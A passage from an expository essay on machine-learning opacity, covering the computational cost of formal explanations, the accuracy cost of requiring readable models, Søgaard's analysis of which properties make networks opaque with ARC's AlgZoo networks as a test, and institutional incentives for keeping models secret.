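| German credit | 31% | 66% | 216 seconds | 3,064 seconds |
| California housing | 16% | 17% | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |

On the loan data, the usual method gave explanations more than twice as long as necessary. The model was right 74% of the time, about the same as the best entries in FICO's challenge, so arranging the interactions in clusters doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much. But these reasons are weaker than the ones defined above, because they hold only while the other inputs stay within a small range of their actual values.

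### Worst cases and typical cases

A hardness proof shows that some models of a given type cannot be explained by any fast method, but not that a particular trained model, such as a bank's, is one of them. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* calls it a misconception that such problems can't be solved at scale, and reports that this is "hardly ever the case" in practice.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) supports this reply with tests on 32 data sets. Its method translates each forest into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For one forest with 8,288 nodes, no explanation took longer than 0.02 seconds to find. But that forest had only nine inputs, and if they were all yes-or-no, brute force would have needed only $3^9$, or 19,683, runs. The method also looks for explanations from which nothing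 can be deleted, which is easier than finding the smallest explanation.

Explaining a model as a whole can be easier than explaining one of its decisions. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes this definition so that the inputs only have to preserve the output with a chosen probability. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have missed payments and have no savings, and that half of all applicants have missed payments and half, independently, have savings. One approved applicant has both missed payments and savings. With no inputs fixed, the chance of approval is 75%. Fixing the missed payments lowers it to 50%, and fixing the savings as well raises it to 100%. Because the chance can fall before it rises, a program can't safely build a reason by adding one input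 at a time.

Averaged over all applicants, the chance of getting the same output never falls as more inputs are fixed. In this example, it rises from 62.5% to 75% to 100%. A program can therefore delete inputs one at a time until no more can be removed. It can do this quickly for any model, including a network, if it averages over a fixed data set. The result is a list of the inputs that matter overall, but the list doesn't describe how they matter, so a person could have it and still not understand the model.

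An explanation that a computer can find quickly may still be hard for a person to understand. For any decision by Burrell's spam filter, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting. But that reason must hold whatever other words the email contains, so it may have to specify that hundreds of words are absent. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability.

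### Readability as a limit on learning

Even if networks are hard to explain, a designer can use a simpler model where it predicts as well. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) ask when this is possible. They leave readability undefined and assume only that someone has sorted the available models, $\mathcal{H}$, into readable and unreadable ones before seeing the training data. Requiring a readable model then means choosing from a smaller set, $\mathcal{H}_I$.

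The error rate of a trained model, $R$, has two parts:

$$R = R^*(\mathcal{H}) + \left(R - R^*(\mathcal{H})\right)$$

The approximation error, $R^*(\mathcal{H})$, is the error rate of the best model in the set $\mathcal{H}$. The rest of a trained model's error is estimation error, which arises because training uses limited data and may miss the best model. Restricting the set can't reduce the approximation error, but it may reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

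Whether readability costs accuracy depends on which effect is larger. In this invented example, the best model of any kind is wrong 5% of the time and the best readable one 8%:

| Training cases | Any model | Readable models only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% + 10% = 15% | 8% + 2% = 10% |
| 100,000 | 5% + 1% = 6% | 8% + 0.2% = 8.2% |

Insisting on a readable model improves the predictions with 1,000 cases but makes them worse with 100,000. At about 7,100 cases, the predictions are equally good with or without that requirement.

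The estimation errors in the table shrink with the square root of the number of cases, as they do in the standard bound:

$$\text{estimation error} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{\text{number of cases}}}$$

The VC dimension of a set of models is the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but can't divide any four points in all 16 ways. If the number of data points is much larger than the VC dimension of the full set, estimation error is small for every model, so a readable model's simplicity can't reduce it much.

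The advantage of simplicity can also disappear when a complicated model is almost never wrong. Estimation error for the full set may then shrink in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the number of cases, rather than the square root of that ratio. With 10,000 cases and a VC dimension of 100, the ratio is 0.01. A readable set with a VC dimension of 4 but no nearly perfect model would keep the square root, giving a bound of 0.02. This may help explain why opaque models do so well on photographs.

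These formulas are upper limits, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that a trained model can do much better than the limit for its set of models. A large network may therefore have less estimation error than its VC dimension suggests, which gives less reason to expect a readable model to perform better on small data sets. The argument also assumes that a whole model is either readable or not, so it doesn't cover models for which people can follow some decisions but not others.

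In these terms, Burrell's claim that useful models have unavoidable complexity means that the best readable model is much worse than the best model of any kind. Whether this is true depends on the task, and the mathematics does not determine it in general.

### A short rule that is hard to find

Sometimes an accurate, readable model exists but training can't find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "approve if A and B, or if C and not D, or if E and F". If a widely believed assumption holds, no fast method can always find a rule of this form with low error, even when one exists that fits the data perfectly.

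But the problem becomes easy if the answer can take another form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all hold, each made by taking one condition from every alternative and joining them with "or", as in "A or C or E". A program can treat every possible requirement as a new input and quickly learn which ones to keep. With 50 original inputs, each plain or negated, there are $100^3$, or a million, new inputs.

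Both forms can give the same answer in every case, but one can be harder to read than the other. If each of the three alternatives has four conditions, the list has $4^3$, or 64, requirements. The task in this example has a short rule, and the opacity comes from the computation needed to find it. Again the proof concerns the worst case, and CORELS found the best short rule list for the Florida data within seconds.

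### What kind of property makes a model opaque?

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque when human limits make it impossible for a scientist to know all the factors that matter to the conclusions drawn from it. A simulation with a trillion steps can meet this definition even if the scientist wrote every line of its code. But the definition covers only the factors that matter, so if a few steps decide the result, the scientist may need to know only those.

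Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen asked in 2024 which properties of neural networks are enough to make a model opaque. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, an input leads to an output. It is training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its weights. Søgaard's test is to take a model that people can understand, such as a small decision tree, add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque:

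| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (many weights) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities with no defined meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (learning from batches of data in sequence) | No | Yes, unless the order can't affect the result |

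Small decision trees and tax systems with thresholds are nonlinear but easy to understand. Small models with continuous values are also easy to follow. Internal quantities needn't make a model hard to understand either, since people readily use combined quantities such as mass, which is volume times density. The training of a model with only two weights can still be opaque if the model learned from thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded.

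Søgaard illustrates the effect of size with an imagined model that classifies film reviews by their words. A person can understand that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, and perhaps that eight outweighed four. As reviews get longer, there are eventually too many words for anyone to hold in mind. Søgaard therefore disagrees with the philosopher John Zerilli, who considers even a large linear model "intelligible" because people can inspect it piece by piece. Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, and Søgaard replies that a rule such as "confident if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2" is nonlinear but perfectly clear.

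The argument about size applies to a whole model but not to every decision, since a huge decision tree may need only 20 questions for each case. The number of weights is also a poor measure of how hard a model is to interpret, because hashing gave Yahoo's shared spam filter fewer weights but made it harder to read.

Søgaard goes further and proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that no small model is inference-opaque. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks that can be used to test this. They have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one network with 32 weights, but they put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 weights and failed.

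That network would fill just over seven pages if printed like Burrell's spam filter, which fills 32. It reads ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each, using the same weights every time. It is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out that one neuron roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another roughly stores how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. They could describe five neurons in this way, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected.

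ARC's demanding standard for understanding a network is to calculate its accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as one could by spending the same computing time on random test cases. The researchers met this standard for a network with ten weights. They examined each region of inputs in which the network behaves like a linear model, and deduced that it fails about once in 13,000 cases. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so this method doesn't work for the network with 432 weights.

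Søgaard could reply that experts can say a lot about that network without meeting ARC's standard. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional interpretation, which connects input to output as a whole, from mechanistic interpretation, which explains how the individual operations produce the result. The network is easy to describe functionally, because it usually finds the second-largest number, but its mechanism remains unclear, including why it fails in nearly one case in 20. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described models with dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

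Søgaard could also count a long sequence of nonlinear steps as a form of size, but then "size" would no longer mean the number of weights, and the hypothesis would be hard to refute. More likely, properties that are harmless one at a time can cause opacity together. Søgaard's test can't rule this out because it adds them one at a time. The network with 432 weights combines nonlinear steps, unnamed internal quantities and repeated use of the same neurons, and it is hard to understand, though a linear model of the same size would be easy to inspect.

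Søgaard also points out that the alternative to an opaque model is often a person whose reasoning is opaque too. A doctor may not know what prompted their own diagnosis, and nobody can print out their reasoning step by step, whereas a network's calculations can be printed.

### Opacity that suits the institution

None of these arguments explains why an institution would keep a model opaque when it has a choice. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, look to incentives for an explanation. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, who is supposed to act for others, has different interests from theirs. Cofone and Strandburg treat public bodies and some private companies as agents of the public when they use models to make decisions about people. Such institutions usually justify secrecy by saying that disclosure would let people game the model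 or help competitors. These reasons can be valid, but they can also hide bias, inefficiency or a lack of effort.

A lender, for example, loses money when a borrower defaults, but bears little of the harm when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It may therefore wrongly refuse many applicants to avoid a few defaults. If the model is secret, the public can't tell whether its decisions reflect this preference or the best available prediction.

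Cofone and Strandburg propose that an institution first publish how often its model errs in each direction and how the errors are distributed across groups, which reveals little to applicants or competitors. If there were large imbalances, the institution would have to disclose more unless it could justify keeping the rest secret. It might then have to reveal the characteristics of the training data or the main design choices, perhaps only to a regulator. Cofone and Strandburg consider technical opacity an overstated obstacle, because institutions can disclose a great deal even about a model that nobody can understand.

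Their argument is mainly about secrecy, and it is weaker as an account of why institutions choose complicated models. The same incentives could plausibly apply, since a company would struggle to charge for a list of three rules that any court could copy. But institutions also have ordinary reasons to choose a network or a large ensemble, such as better predictions or software their engineers already know. To show that an incentive to be opaque determined the choice, one would need to know which readable models the institution tested and how well they predicted. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal could help regulators obtain that information.
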